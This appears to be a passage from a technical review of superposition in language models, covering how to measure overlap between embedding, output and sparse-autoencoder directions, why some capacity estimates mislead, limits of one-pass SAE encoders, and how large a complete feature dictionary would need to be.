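A language model has several sets of directions whose overlap can be measured. Token embeddings are the vectors the model looks up for its input tokens. The output weights contain one vector per vocabulary token, and that vector's dot product with the final activations gives the token's score as the next token. A sparse autoencoder trained on one layer gives a third set, its dictionary directions.

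Embeddings and output vectors represent tokens, and each token has many features. Suppose "cat" and "dog" each have ten equally strong features with orthogonal directions, and share only the feature "animal". Their embeddings overlap by 0.1 even though none of the features interfere. Dictionary directions are closer to what the theory describes, but they need not match the network's features. Shi and colleagues cite sparse autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

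Given m directions in d dimensions, the measurement has four steps:

1. Subtract the mean vector from every direction, keeping the uncentred set for comparison.
2. Scale every direction to length one.
3. Compute the average squared overlap, the largest absolute overlap and a histogram of all overlaps.
4. Compare each result with the Welch floor, where it applies, and with random vectors for the same m and d.

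The average squared overlap takes little computation. If A is the matrix with the directions as columns, the squared entries of AᵀA and AAᵀ have the same sum, and AAᵀ has only d rows and d columns. In the running example, AAᵀ has 17 million entries, while AᵀA has a trillion. Finding the largest overlap still requires checking all 500 billion pairs.

| In 4,096 dimensions | 32,000 directions | 1,000,000 directions |
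|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square overlap, Welch floor | 0.0146 | 0.01559 |
| Root-mean-square overlap, random vectors | 0.0156 | 0.01563 |
| Mean plus two standard deviations, random vectors | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Largest overlap, typical random set | 0.094 | 0.11 |

A few duplicated directions hardly change the average overlap, and the largest overlap may describe only a single pair, such as "cat" and "Cat". Scaling feature directions to length one removes differences in length, even though longer directions cause more interference. It also gives a token that almost never occurs as much weight as a common one.

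Comparisons between models also need the random baseline, because random vectors overlap less as their dimension d increases. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that the average squared overlap of output vectors across four model families falls roughly in proportion to 1/d, as it does for random vectors.

### The common shift

Centring matters because token vectors often share a large component. For m unit vectors with mean ā, the average overlap over all pairs is (m‖ā‖² − 1)/(m − 1), or about ‖ā‖² for large m. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small, reports that output vectors have an average cosine of 0.518 with their mean. If the averages cover the model's whole vocabulary, the average overlap between two output vectors is at least 0.518², or about 0.27. This is about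 seven times the root-mean-square overlap of random vectors in the model's 768 dimensions.

Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) argued in *Too Much in Common* that such vectors spread almost evenly around their own mean, and that the whole set has shifted away from the origin. Earlier researchers had instead described the vectors as crowded into a narrow cone.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, traced the shift in the mean output vector to the optimiser. On each training example, the gradients for the output vectors add up to zero because the predicted probabilities add up to one, so plain gradient descent doesn't move the mean. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each token's update by a running estimate of the size of that token's gradients. This gives rare tokens relatively larger steps, so the steps no longer cancel and the mean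 drifts.

In tests on models with 125 to 760 million parameters, the length of the mean vector was 63–82% of the vectors' average length. If all the vectors had the same length, their average overlap would be 0.40 to 0.67. Making Adam use the same divisor for every token reduced the length ratio to 1–3%.

Subtracting the mean from the output weights leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged because it changes every token's score by the same amount (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026, *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*). With dictionary directions, however, each active latent adds a copy of the shared component, scaled by the latent's value. The total varies from input to input and affects a tied readout. Other readouts can avoid it, as in the earlier construction where features were still readable although their directions had cosines of 0.9. Overlap measured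 without centring can therefore overstate interference for readouts that avoid the shared component, while centring can hide interference that affects a tied readout.

### Estimating capacity from embeddings

Guha measured the uncentred cosines between token embeddings in 45 open models to estimate each model's tolerance for overlap. Most pairs of tokens are unrelated and have cosines near zero, while related pairs such as "cat" and "cats" form a longer tail on the right. Guha set the tolerance at two standard deviations above the mean, intending to separate incidental from meaningful similarity.

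The estimate was between 0.044 and 0.100 in 31 of the models and above 0.20 in the other 14, reaching 0.999 in Gemma 7B. Guha interpreted the high values as evidence that these 14 models don't use superposition in their embeddings, but did not determine why the models split into two groups.

The common shift probably explains part of the split between the high and low classes. Nearly all the models in the high class use the same matrix for embeddings and output weights, and Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg attribute the shift to the output side. A shift would also produce average cosines like those in this class, which are typically 0.1 to 0.9. The shift can't be the only cause, because a few models with a shared matrix are in the low class and some with separate matrices are in the high one. Repeating the measurement after centring would show how much of the split remains.

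For models in the low class, Guha converted the tolerance into a number of directions. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an estimated tolerance of 0.0645. For this model, a four-constant version of the formula, fitted to optimised vectors, gives about 40 million directions.

### A threshold is not a largest overlap

Guha turned to optimised vectors because the formula fitted to random ones seemed to fail. At an overlap of 0.0645 in 4,096 dimensions, that formula allows only 277 directions, but Llama 2 7B has 32,000 embeddings. Guha concluded that training had packed the embeddings much more tightly than chance would.

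The comparison mixes two statistics, because the formula describes the largest overlap in a set, while many pairs exceed 0.0645. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, about 2.3% of pairs, or 12 million of the 512 million, lie above that level. The related tokens in the right tail lie above it by design. For 32,000 random vectors, Guha's formula gives a largest overlap of about 0.088. The embeddings would show tighter packing only if their largest overlap were smaller than that.

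Random vectors fail the same test. The overlaps of 32,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/64, so Guha's method would estimate their tolerance at 0.031. At that tolerance, the random formula allows fewer than four directions, even though there are 32,000 random vectors. The mismatch for Llama 2 7B is therefore not evidence about the effects of training.

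A like-for-like comparison points the other way. The estimate for Llama 2 7B is about twice the value for random vectors. We can also put a floor under its average squared overlap. For any mean M and standard deviation s,

(M + 2s)² ≤ 5(M² + s²)

and M² + s² is the average squared overlap. For Llama 2 7B it is therefore at least 0.0645²/5 = 0.00083, or 3.4 times the random value of 1/4,096. The same calculation gives at least 1.5 times the random value for every model in the low class. On average, then, these embeddings overlap more than random vectors do. That is what we would expect if related tokens share features, and it is no evidence of unusually efficient packing.

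### How far the estimate moves

The 40 million figure is also extremely sensitive to poorly justified choices. The table applies Guha's formulas in 4,096 dimensions. The rows with one and three standard deviations assume the average cosine is close to zero.

| Embeddings | Tolerance rule | Formula | Overlap | Estimated directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Mean plus one standard deviation | Four constants | 0.032 | 100,000 |
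| Llama 2 7B | Mean plus two | Four constants | 0.0645 | 40 million |
| Llama 2 7B | Mean plus three | Four constants | 0.097 | 60 billion |
| Llama 2 7B | Mean plus two | One constant | 0.0645 | 2.2 billion |
| Qwen 3 235B | Mean plus two | Four constants | 0.049 | 1.8 million |
| Mistral 7B | Mean plus two | Four constants | 0.070 | 133 million |
| Random vectors | Mean plus two | Four constants | 0.031 | 86,000 |

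The two formulas fit the optimised vectors almost equally well, with average errors of 5.4% and 7.9% in the overlap, but their estimates for Llama 2 7B differ by a factor of 54. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, which stop at 32,000 vectors. The figure of 40 million is not an upper bound, although Guha calls it one, because the Delsarte–Goethals codes provide 17 billion directions with less than half as much overlap.

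Guha acknowledges that the absolute numbers are unreliable and recommends the estimate for comparing models. But the comparisons are also flawed, because the method treats all observed overlap as overlap the model can tolerate. A model whose tokens share more features therefore gets a higher capacity estimate. Mistral 7B scores 75 times as high as Qwen 3 235B because its embeddings are more alike, which is no reason to think it has room for more features.

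### Being close to the Welch floor

Borobia and colleagues measured 40 released matrices and did not use tokens. Of these matrices, 24 were sparse autoencoder dictionaries and 16 were sets of output weights from the neurons inside a model's layers. The matrices came from five model families and had 576 to 4,096 dimensions, with 4.5 to 85 directions per dimension.

Their statistic is the interference left by the best linear readout, relative to the Welch floor. It starts from the leverage of each direction,

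hᵢ = aᵢᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ

The leverages hᵢ of the m feature directions add up to d. For a readout that returns feature i at full strength, the smallest possible sum of squared dot products with the other feature directions is 1/hᵢ − 1. If every leverage equals d/m, these minimums add up to the Welch floor, m(m − d)/d. Unequal leverages raise the total, so its ratio to the floor measures how unevenly the directions share the d dimensions.

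The 40 matrices had ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018, while random sets of matching shapes reached at most 1.0005. A ratio near 1 is therefore weak evidence of learned packing.

The ratio also differs from raw overlap because it describes only the interference that a linear readout can't remove. If we start with evenly spread directions whose mean is zero and add the same long component to each along a new dimension, each leverage changes by only 1/m, so the ratio stays close to 1 however large the cosines become.

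Fitting a sparse autoencoder might produce uneven directions regardless of the data. To test this, Borobia and colleagues used the same method to train dictionaries on SmolLM2-135M and on a randomly initialised copy of it. The random copy's dictionaries had ratios of only 1.0038 to 1.0065, and the trained model's were further from the floor in all ten layers. The excess seems to come from what the model learned, though the evidence comes from only one pair of models.

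The ratio varied more with depth than with dictionary size. In Qwen3-8B, it was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at the last layer measured. Making a Pythia-160m dictionary 16 times larger raised the ratio only from 1.067 to 1.073.

Unequal column lengths and inactive latents can both distort the ratio. Shrinking a few columns of a random matrix raises the ratio by more than any released dictionary exceeds the random baseline, so all columns need to be scaled to the same length before the comparison. Latents that never become active still affect the leverage of the others, but the study couldn't identify them because it didn't use activation data.

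### When overlap helps

There is generally no reason to expect a network to spread its features evenly, because real features don't occur independently. Prieto and colleagues could study this directly in networks that reconstruct lists of words, because the true features are known.

"Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too rare to get nearly independent directions. The network's reconstruction explained almost none of the variance of one of these words when it appeared alone, but more than half in ordinary text, because related words contributed to the reconstruction. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test samples that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading.

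The learned directions for the names of the months formed a circle in calendar order. Their overlaps carry information about which words tend to occur together; January, for example, occurs more often with December and February than with August. No two of the directions were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in which months were present.

Words with related meanings also formed clusters when the network had only 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could read the 522 most frequent words to a set standard, while another 4,073 met that standard only with the ReLU.

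Clusters and circles like these raise the average squared overlap above its value for random vectors, and using that value as the baseline treats the whole increase as harmful. To tell whether overlap helps, we have to compare how well a feature can be read in its usual context with how well it can be read on its own.

Overlap can arise without any correlation between features. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the relative position of two US cities, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any others. A linear readout explained 98% of the variance in the map coordinates of cities it hadn't been fitted on. Keeping only the coordinates in the embeddings reduced the network's accuracy from 97.9% to just 93.2%, while removing the coordinates reduced it to 22.4%.

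The network had 1,000 city embeddings but mainly used two features, the coordinates. Counting each city as a feature would overstate the number of features and make the similarity between neighbouring cities look like interference.

### Circles, planes and curves

Similar shapes occur in language models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be separate features if they vary independently. A circle of weekdays can't be split this way, because its two coordinates depend on each other and are usually both nonzero.

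One way to find such features is to group a sparse autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity and reconstruct activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, this method revealed circles for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, it revealed circles for days and months.

They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the model's activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the remaining dimensions with their average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly despite having a circle, so finding a shape in a model's activations doesn't establish that the model can calculate with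 it.

The circle in Mistral 7B also has meaningful positions between the days. Activations for "very early on Monday" lie closer to Sunday, and those for "very late on Monday" lie closer to Tuesday. This suggests a continuous variable rather than seven separate features.

Multidimensional features distort overlap measurements based on single directions. Seven directions evenly spaced around a circle overlap with their neighbours by 0.62, and twelve overlap by 0.87, although each set occupies only two dimensions. A sparse autoencoder can make this worse, because its sparsity penalty discourages spanning the plane with two latents that would both have to be active for most points. Engels and colleagues therefore expect the autoencoder to learn many similar latents around the circle. The largest overlap in the dictionary is then between latents for the same feature, and the number of latents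 overstates the number of features. Measuring overlap between whole groups of latents avoids both problems.

Networks represent some variables as curves in more than two dimensions. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2's learned vectors for token positions formed a helix. Counting each position as a separate feature would turn this one variable into about a thousand features.

It is unclear how common these features are. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents in a test for irreducibility, but the researchers found few other groups they could interpret. Their method may miss features with more than two dimensions, or there may be few to find.

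### Errors and how to recognise them

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Comparing a typical overlap with a limit on the largest one | Random vectors fail the same comparison |
| Mistaking a common shift for crowding | The average overlap is well above zero and nearly disappears after centring |
| Taking closeness to the Welch floor as learned packing | A random set of the same size is just as close |
| Trusting a capacity from a fitted formula | A slightly different tolerance or formula changes the count many times over |
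| Counting helpful overlap as interference | Readings are more accurate in a feature's usual context than on its own |
| Counting points on a circle, map or curve as separate features | A few coordinates predict where new points will lie |

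## Whether a sparse autoencoder can read what a layer stores

Even a sparse autoencoder with enough latents for every feature in a layer must learn the feature directions and infer the feature values on each input. It can fail at either task and still reconstruct the activations well.

### One pass of dot products

For each latent, a standard encoder takes the dot product of the activations with a readout direction, adds a bias and applies an activation function. Besides ReLU, common choices are JumpReLU, which sets every value below a learned threshold to zero, and TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values.

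With ReLU or JumpReLU, each latent is the kind of readout that Garg and colleagues analysed for binary features, so the width needed to handle every combination of k active features grows roughly as k². Their result doesn't directly cover TopK, whose threshold depends on the other latents' readings, but it too chooses latents by comparing single dot products. On typical inputs in the running example, with random directions, one pass handles about 45 active binary features, while ℓ1 minimisation handles about 372.

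O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a one-pass encoder can't recover every sparse input exactly, even if an iterative decoder could. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap, because a trained encoder spreads (amortises) the computation of finding sparse values over all inputs instead of solving each one separately.

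The proof needs only two active features. Suppose feature i is active alone with value 1, and the encoder correctly returns 1. If feature j also becomes active, the reading for i changes by rᵢ · aⱼ. The correct answer is still 1, so rᵢ · aⱼ must be zero. The reading must also follow the feature's own value, so rᵢ · aᵢ = 1. The m × m table of these dot products is therefore the identity matrix, which has rank m, but its rank can't exceed d. The published proof uses a ReLU without biases. The same steps work with biases, JumpReLU or TopK, since these all pass on an active feature's reading unchanged.

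The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, and it no longer applies if we accept any error at all. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the theorem is consistent with earlier guarantees for ReLU encoders, which hold only for most inputs drawn from a random distribution.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate that when 100 features out of a million are active, iterative decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear decoding about 20,000. By these estimates, a layer with 4,096 dimensions is wide enough only for iterative decoding. They set unknown constants to 1 in both estimates, but their simulations suggest a constant near 2 for iterative decoding, which raises its requirement to about 1,840 dimensions. The Welch argument shows that a linear readout needs at least 37,700 dimensions to keep errors below 1/2 for every combination of active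 features, so the layer's width still falls between the two requirements.

Poor training can also cause a gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return the best sparse values.

### Encoders that repeat the step

One way to narrow the gap is to build an iterative decoder into the encoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) does this with MP-SAE, whose encoder uses matching pursuit to select one latent at a time. Training adjusts the dictionary through all the steps.

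The first test used 20 synthetic features in a two-level tree, where three of the 11 parent features had three children each. Standard sparse autoencoders merged the children's directions with their parents'. MP-SAE recovered the relations between and within levels, unless the features within a level overlapped too strongly. In four image models, it also explained more variance than the standard autoencoders with the same number of active latents.

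The MP-SAE dictionaries had more total overlap than standard ones, as measured by the Babel function, but the latents active together on an input overlapped less. A dictionary can therefore suit step-by-step reading even if its latents overlap too much to be read well in a single pass.

Matching pursuit misreads values when directions overlap. Suppose two features have values 1 and 0.5 and their directions overlap by 0.4. The first step assigns 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the stronger feature, and the second assigns 0.42 to the weaker one. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out, MP-SAE never corrects the first value. It also can't deselect a latent it selected by mistake.

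Vompa's IHT-SAE, introduced in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, instead starts from the output of a TopK encoder and revises all its estimates together in rounds of iterative hard thresholding. Vompa compared the encoders on the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with 32 active latents and four latents per dimension. The loss columns show how much each model's error increases when reconstructions replace its activations.

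| Encoder | Approximate cost, in TopK passes | CLIP variance explained | CLIP loss increase | Qwen3-4B loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 1 | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT, 4 rounds | 5 | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT, 16 rounds | 17 | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP, 32 steps | 16 | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, both iterative methods helped, and most of the gain from IHT came in the first four rounds. On Qwen3-4B, only matching pursuit helped much, and 16 rounds of IHT did worse than a single pass. Vompa attributes this to the language model's few extremely large coefficients, which matching pursuit can subtract first. All the encoders explained about 99.9% of the variance in Qwen3-4B's activations, so explained variance alone would not have revealed the threefold difference in the loss increase.

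Iterative decoding takes a lot of computation when the dictionary is large. In the running example, comparing one activation vector with a million directions takes about 4.1 billion multiplications. Barin-Pacela and colleagues read values with 200 iterations of FISTA, an accelerated form of iterative soft thresholding, which would take at least 820 billion multiplications per token in this example. Matching pursuit needs about one comparison with the whole dictionary for each active latent.

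### Perfect reconstruction from the wrong directions

All these encoders read values along the dictionary's directions, and those directions may be wrong even when reconstruction is perfect. Suppose "December" has the direction (1, 0), "Christmas" has (0, 1), and half of the training texts mention only December while the other half mention both. The activations are then either (1, 0) or (1, 1).

The true directions reconstruct both kinds of text exactly. So does a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), whose second latent means "December and Christmas". This wrong dictionary needs only one active latent per text, while the true one needs two whenever both features are present. On those texts, the wrong dictionary's latent values also add up to less, 1.41 instead of 2. It therefore has a lower training loss whether the loss penalises the number of active latents or their total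 value, and more data of the same kind won't change that.

The mistake shows up on a text about Christmas in July, which has activations (0, 1). One encoder that fits the training texts perfectly uses the readout directions (1, −1) and (0, 1.41). On the new text it returns 0 and 1.41, so the reconstruction is (1, 1), which wrongly includes December. The best nonnegative values for this text are 0 and 0.71, which give a reconstruction of (0.5, 0.5). These values reduce the error but can't eliminate it, because the "Christmas" direction is missing.

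This failure occurs because the training texts never mention Christmas without December. Superposition doesn't contribute, since there are only two features in two dimensions.

### When the data determine the directions

Earlier results on compressed sensing assumed the directions were known. Guaranteeing that they can be learned requires further assumptions about which features occur together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite classical theorems showing that the data determine the dictionary of directions if the data are sparse and contain enough different combinations of features.

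*Complete or Sparse* (2026) shows that, for networks that learn to predict labels, sparse coding can recover the underlying features from polysemantic activations if the features are sparse and small sets of their directions are linearly independent. The paper offers this as an explanation for why sparse autoencoders work. But sparse coding searches for the best feature values on each input, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder's one-pass encoder will find them.

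Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, don't require the number of features to be known in advance. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- Each input has at most a fixed number of active features, with no negative values.
- Features have substantial values, on average, when they are active.
- Among the inputs that activate one feature, the share that also activate any particular other feature is far below 1/√m.
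- The overlaps between feature directions approach zero as the problem grows.

Under these conditions, any other dictionary that explains the data and meets the same conditions must contain nearly the same directions, except that it may split one feature into several latents. The proof shows that suitable weighted sums of the activation vectors approximately isolate each direction. Intuitively, the average of all the activation vectors on which "French" is active points close to the "French" direction, because all of them contain that direction and any other feature appears in only a few.

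The co-occurrence condition is strict. With a million features, 1/√m is 0.1%. A feature active on 1% of tokens violates the condition even if it is independent of all the others, because it is also active on about 1% of the tokens that activate any other feature. In the Christmas example, the share is 100%. The theorem therefore covers rare features that seldom occur together, but many features of language are common or often occur together.

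Chen and colleagues also proved that a simplified version of their training algorithm, bias adaptation, can find the feature directions. The full algorithm adjusts each latent's bias so that the latent is active on a chosen share of inputs. The simplified version keeps the bias fixed, and the proof assumes that the feature directions are random Gaussian vectors. Under suitable conditions and with enough training steps, for each feature, at least one latent's direction comes arbitrarily close to the feature's direction. In simulations with 256 features, 48 dimensions and 2,048 latents, recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256 = 1/16, as the theory predicted.

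If a layer's activations determined the dictionary and training found it, separate training runs would learn the same dictionary. On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Chen and colleagues found that a more elaborate version of their method learned more consistent latents across random seeds than TopK did. Training with a penalty on total latent values was even more consistent in three of four comparisons, so the method with the recovery guarantee wasn't always the most stable.

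*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives a closed-form solution for sparse autoencoders under the superposition model and shows that full recovery of the features isn't guaranteed in general. Some features shrink in the solution and others vanish. These failures arise when features aren't sparse enough, so they don't contradict the positive theorem, which assumes very sparse features. The proposed remedy, reweighting the training objective, improved recovery in experiments but doesn't remove the need for assumptions about the data.

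### New combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested what happens when familiar features appear in unfamiliar combinations. They generated sparse lists of feature values and compressed them with a random matrix. The first feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. A classifier then had to predict from the latent values whether the first feature exceeded 0.5.

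With FISTA and the true directions, this classifier was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, so the activations did contain the information. Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over a classifier applied directly to the activations. Dictionary learning that used FISTA on every input did better than the direct classifier with up to 500 features (92% accuracy against 83%), but did worse on larger problems.

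To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They scored recovery by the correlation between each latent and its best-matching true feature. For most autoencoders the score stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while dictionary learning with FISTA reached 0.75–0.95 before it also deteriorated at larger sizes. They concluded that the dictionary was limiting recovery, and that a better encoder couldn't compensate for wrong dictionary directions.

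The TopK results suggest that the bottleneck depends on the size of the problem. With 100 features, the TopK dictionary closely matched the true directions, with an average cosine of 0.93. Yet only 49% of the latents that its encoder activated were correct, and the recovery score stayed around 0.35–0.45 regardless of the amount of training data. Replacing the encoder with FISTA while keeping the same dictionary gave a score of about 0.87 on new combinations, so the encoder was the main problem at this size.

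With 5,000 features, ten of them active, the average cosine was only 0.2–0.35 for both the autoencoders and dictionary learning with FISTA. TopK activated about the right number of latents, but only 3% of them were correct. ReLU activated about 120, of which fewer than 1% were correct. Using FISTA with a better-chosen penalty raised the ReLU dictionary's score from 0.25 to 0.4, compared with 0.95 for FISTA with the true directions.

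In the 100-feature problem, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,000 raised the recovery score of dictionary learning with FISTA from about 0.5 to 0.98. The autoencoders barely improved, and the JumpReLU version got worse. These experiments used random directions and independent feature values, so they don't show how large a dictionary for a language model could be before learning fails.

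### What later layers could read

Vompa inferred that a network might store features that its own later layers can use but a sparse autoencoder can't read.

The inference fails for a single neuron in the next layer. A standard neuron reads the activations in the same way as a latent, so an encoder could give a latent the neuron's weights and make it respond to the same inputs. A one-pass encoder could therefore detect any feature that such a neuron can, although training may not find the right weights. These bounds don't cover neurons that multiply two dot products, which many recent language models use.

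Two nonlinear steps in a row can do more. Take the three directions at 120 degrees, with nonnegative values and at most two active features. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the dot products of the activations with the three directions. Then

z₁ = ⅔ ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + ReLU(y₂ − y₃))

gives the exact value of feature 1, and swapping the indices gives the other two. The inner ReLU finds the smaller of y₂ and y₃, and the outer one compares y₁ with it.

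If features 1 and 2 have values 1 and 0.1, the dot products y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 0.95, −0.4 and −0.55. A tied readout with a ReLU misses feature 2 because y₂ is negative. Adding a bias doesn't help, because y₂ is also −0.4 when feature 1 is active alone with value 0.8. The two-step formula recovers feature 2's value of 0.1 exactly. O'Neill and colleagues' theorem shows that no one-pass encoder can recover all these values exactly. Two layers of neurons can therefore recover a feature that such an encoder can't.

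Later layers working together could therefore do the inference, but the evidence that language models do this is weak. The best support is Vompa's result on Qwen3-4B, where replacing TopK with matching pursuit cut the loss increase from 0.100 to 0.041. The TopK reconstruction was clearly missing something later layers use. But each encoder was trained with its own dictionary, so the improvement could come from better directions, and a better-trained one-pass encoder might also have captured what was missing.

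O'Neill and colleagues tested more powerful encoders on GPT-2 Small. They had a language model write a description of each latent and then use that description to predict when the latent would be active. The median prediction score was 0.83 out of 1 for an encoder with an extra hidden layer and about 0.6 for both a standard encoder and an iterative one. The iterative encoder also reconstructed activations less accurately than the standard one, which may reflect poor tuning. Latents that are easy to describe need not be features that GPT-2 uses, and earlier researchers had kept encoders simple partly to avoid extracting information that the model does not use.

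Barin-Pacela and colleagues' test on the language model Gemma-2-2B suggests the opposite. Across eight text-classification tasks, classifiers using values from dictionary learning with FISTA averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for those using a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for a linear classifier on the raw activations. The linear classifier needs only one dot product and a threshold for a two-way choice, so nearly all the useful information was available in one pass, but the autoencoder lost some of it. The tasks involved broad properties such as topic or sentiment, which are probably easier to read than weak features in dense superposition. The tasks also didn't test new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations in natural text.

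A direct test would need to find a feature in a language model's activations that an iterative decoder can read but the best one-pass readout trained with labels can't. It would also need to show that editing the feature changes the model's later behaviour in the expected way. None of these experiments does both, and Vompa describes the connection between linear accessibility and how language models work as speculative.

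## How large a complete dictionary would have to be

A dictionary is complete if it contains every feature that the network represents or uses. Completeness matters for safety arguments that depend on having checked every feature. Packing bounds can't show that a dictionary is complete, because they limit how many directions could exist in a layer, not how many the network uses.

Suppose the dictionary in the running example contains a million features, all with Kerdock directions. The layer has room for another 7,392,704 with no overlap above 1/64, and the network might use all of them or none. At an overlap limit of 0.1, known constructions leave room for tens of trillions.

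We can't infer the number of features from the amount of interference either. With random directions, the typical error of a tied readout is √(k/d), which depends on the number of active features, not the total number. Increasing the total from one million to eight million only reduces the number of active features covered by the typical-case guarantee from 26 to 24. The limits on computation also don't help, because they apply to architectures that must be able to perform every task in a family. To estimate the size of a complete dictionary, we need to know how often features occur.

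### The cost of catching rare features

If a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, the chance that it never appears among U independent tokens is (1 − p)ᵁ, or about e^(−pU). *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) uses this formula to explain why repeating stored activations can't replace more varied data. Repetition gives the autoencoder more chances to fit the features in its data, but it can't add features that the data lacks.

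Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the nth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/n. Suppose features follow the same law, with pₙ = 1/n. A dictionary with one latent for each of the N most common features then covers features with frequencies as low as 1/N.

Koriagin and colleagues measured how much data this takes. They trained sparse autoencoders on a layer of Llama-3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, as in the running example. They varied the number of distinct activation vectors while keeping the total amount of training fixed. With their largest training budget, reconstruction stopped improving noticeably at 20–40 million distinct vectors for 16,000 latents and 160–320 million for 128,000. At every size they tried, this was about 1,250 to 2,500 vectors per latent. Under the assumed law, the rarest feature in each dictionary would appear about that many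 times.

Extending this ratio to larger dictionaries gives the following requirements for a 4,096-dimensional layer. The compute column assumes one pass over the data and compute proportional to the number of latents times the number of training tokens.

| Rarest feature caught | Latents | Weights in the dictionary and encoder | Distinct activation vectors | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
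| 1 in 100,000 tokens | 100,000 | 0.8 billion | 125–250 million | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 8.2 billion | 1.25–2.5 billion | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.25–2.5 trillion | 100 million |

A single layer's dictionary for the running example's million features would therefore have about as many weights as an entire 8-billion-parameter language model. The dictionary's training data would fill 10 to 20 terabytes at two bytes per number. Finding features ten times rarer would take 100 times as much compute.

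The size of a complete dictionary depends strongly on the exponent of the power law. If pₙ is proportional to 1/nˢ, the number of latents needed to reach frequency p grows as p^(−1/s), the data as 1/p and the compute as p^(−1−1/s). Reaching features 100 times rarer requires 10 times as many latents if s = 2, but 10,000 times as many if s = 1/2. Nobody knows the exponent for a language model's features, because measuring it would require a complete list of them.

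Rare features can also matter collectively. If a layer had a billion features, and the nth most common were active with probability pₙ = 1/n, about 21 would be active on an average token. The million most common would account for about 14 of these, so a dictionary containing only those million would miss about a third of the active features on average.

The data requirement in the table is probably too low for the rarest features. Koriagin and colleagues treated a buffer of vectors as large enough when it came within 0.005 of the best explained variance. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens hardly affects explained variance, and has a 73% chance of being absent from even 320 million tokens.

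### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and later models

In the best-known test of coverage, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

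Templeton and colleagues then checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories, which were chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A concept's frequency largely determined whether it had a latent. In all three dictionaries, the chance of finding one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents (those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens). This is close to what the 1/n law predicts. They concluded that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

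An eightfold increase in dictionary size gave only a little over four times as many live latents. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, which left about 12 million live ones, compared with 2.7 million in the middle one. Some of the latents counted as dead may have worked, though, because a latent for a feature that occurs once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million.

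The search for concepts could also miss latents that existed. For each concept, the researchers looked only at the five most active latents at the end of a short prompt, and relied on a language model's descriptions of them. Even if a concept has no latent of its own, the reconstruction may still contain the information. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

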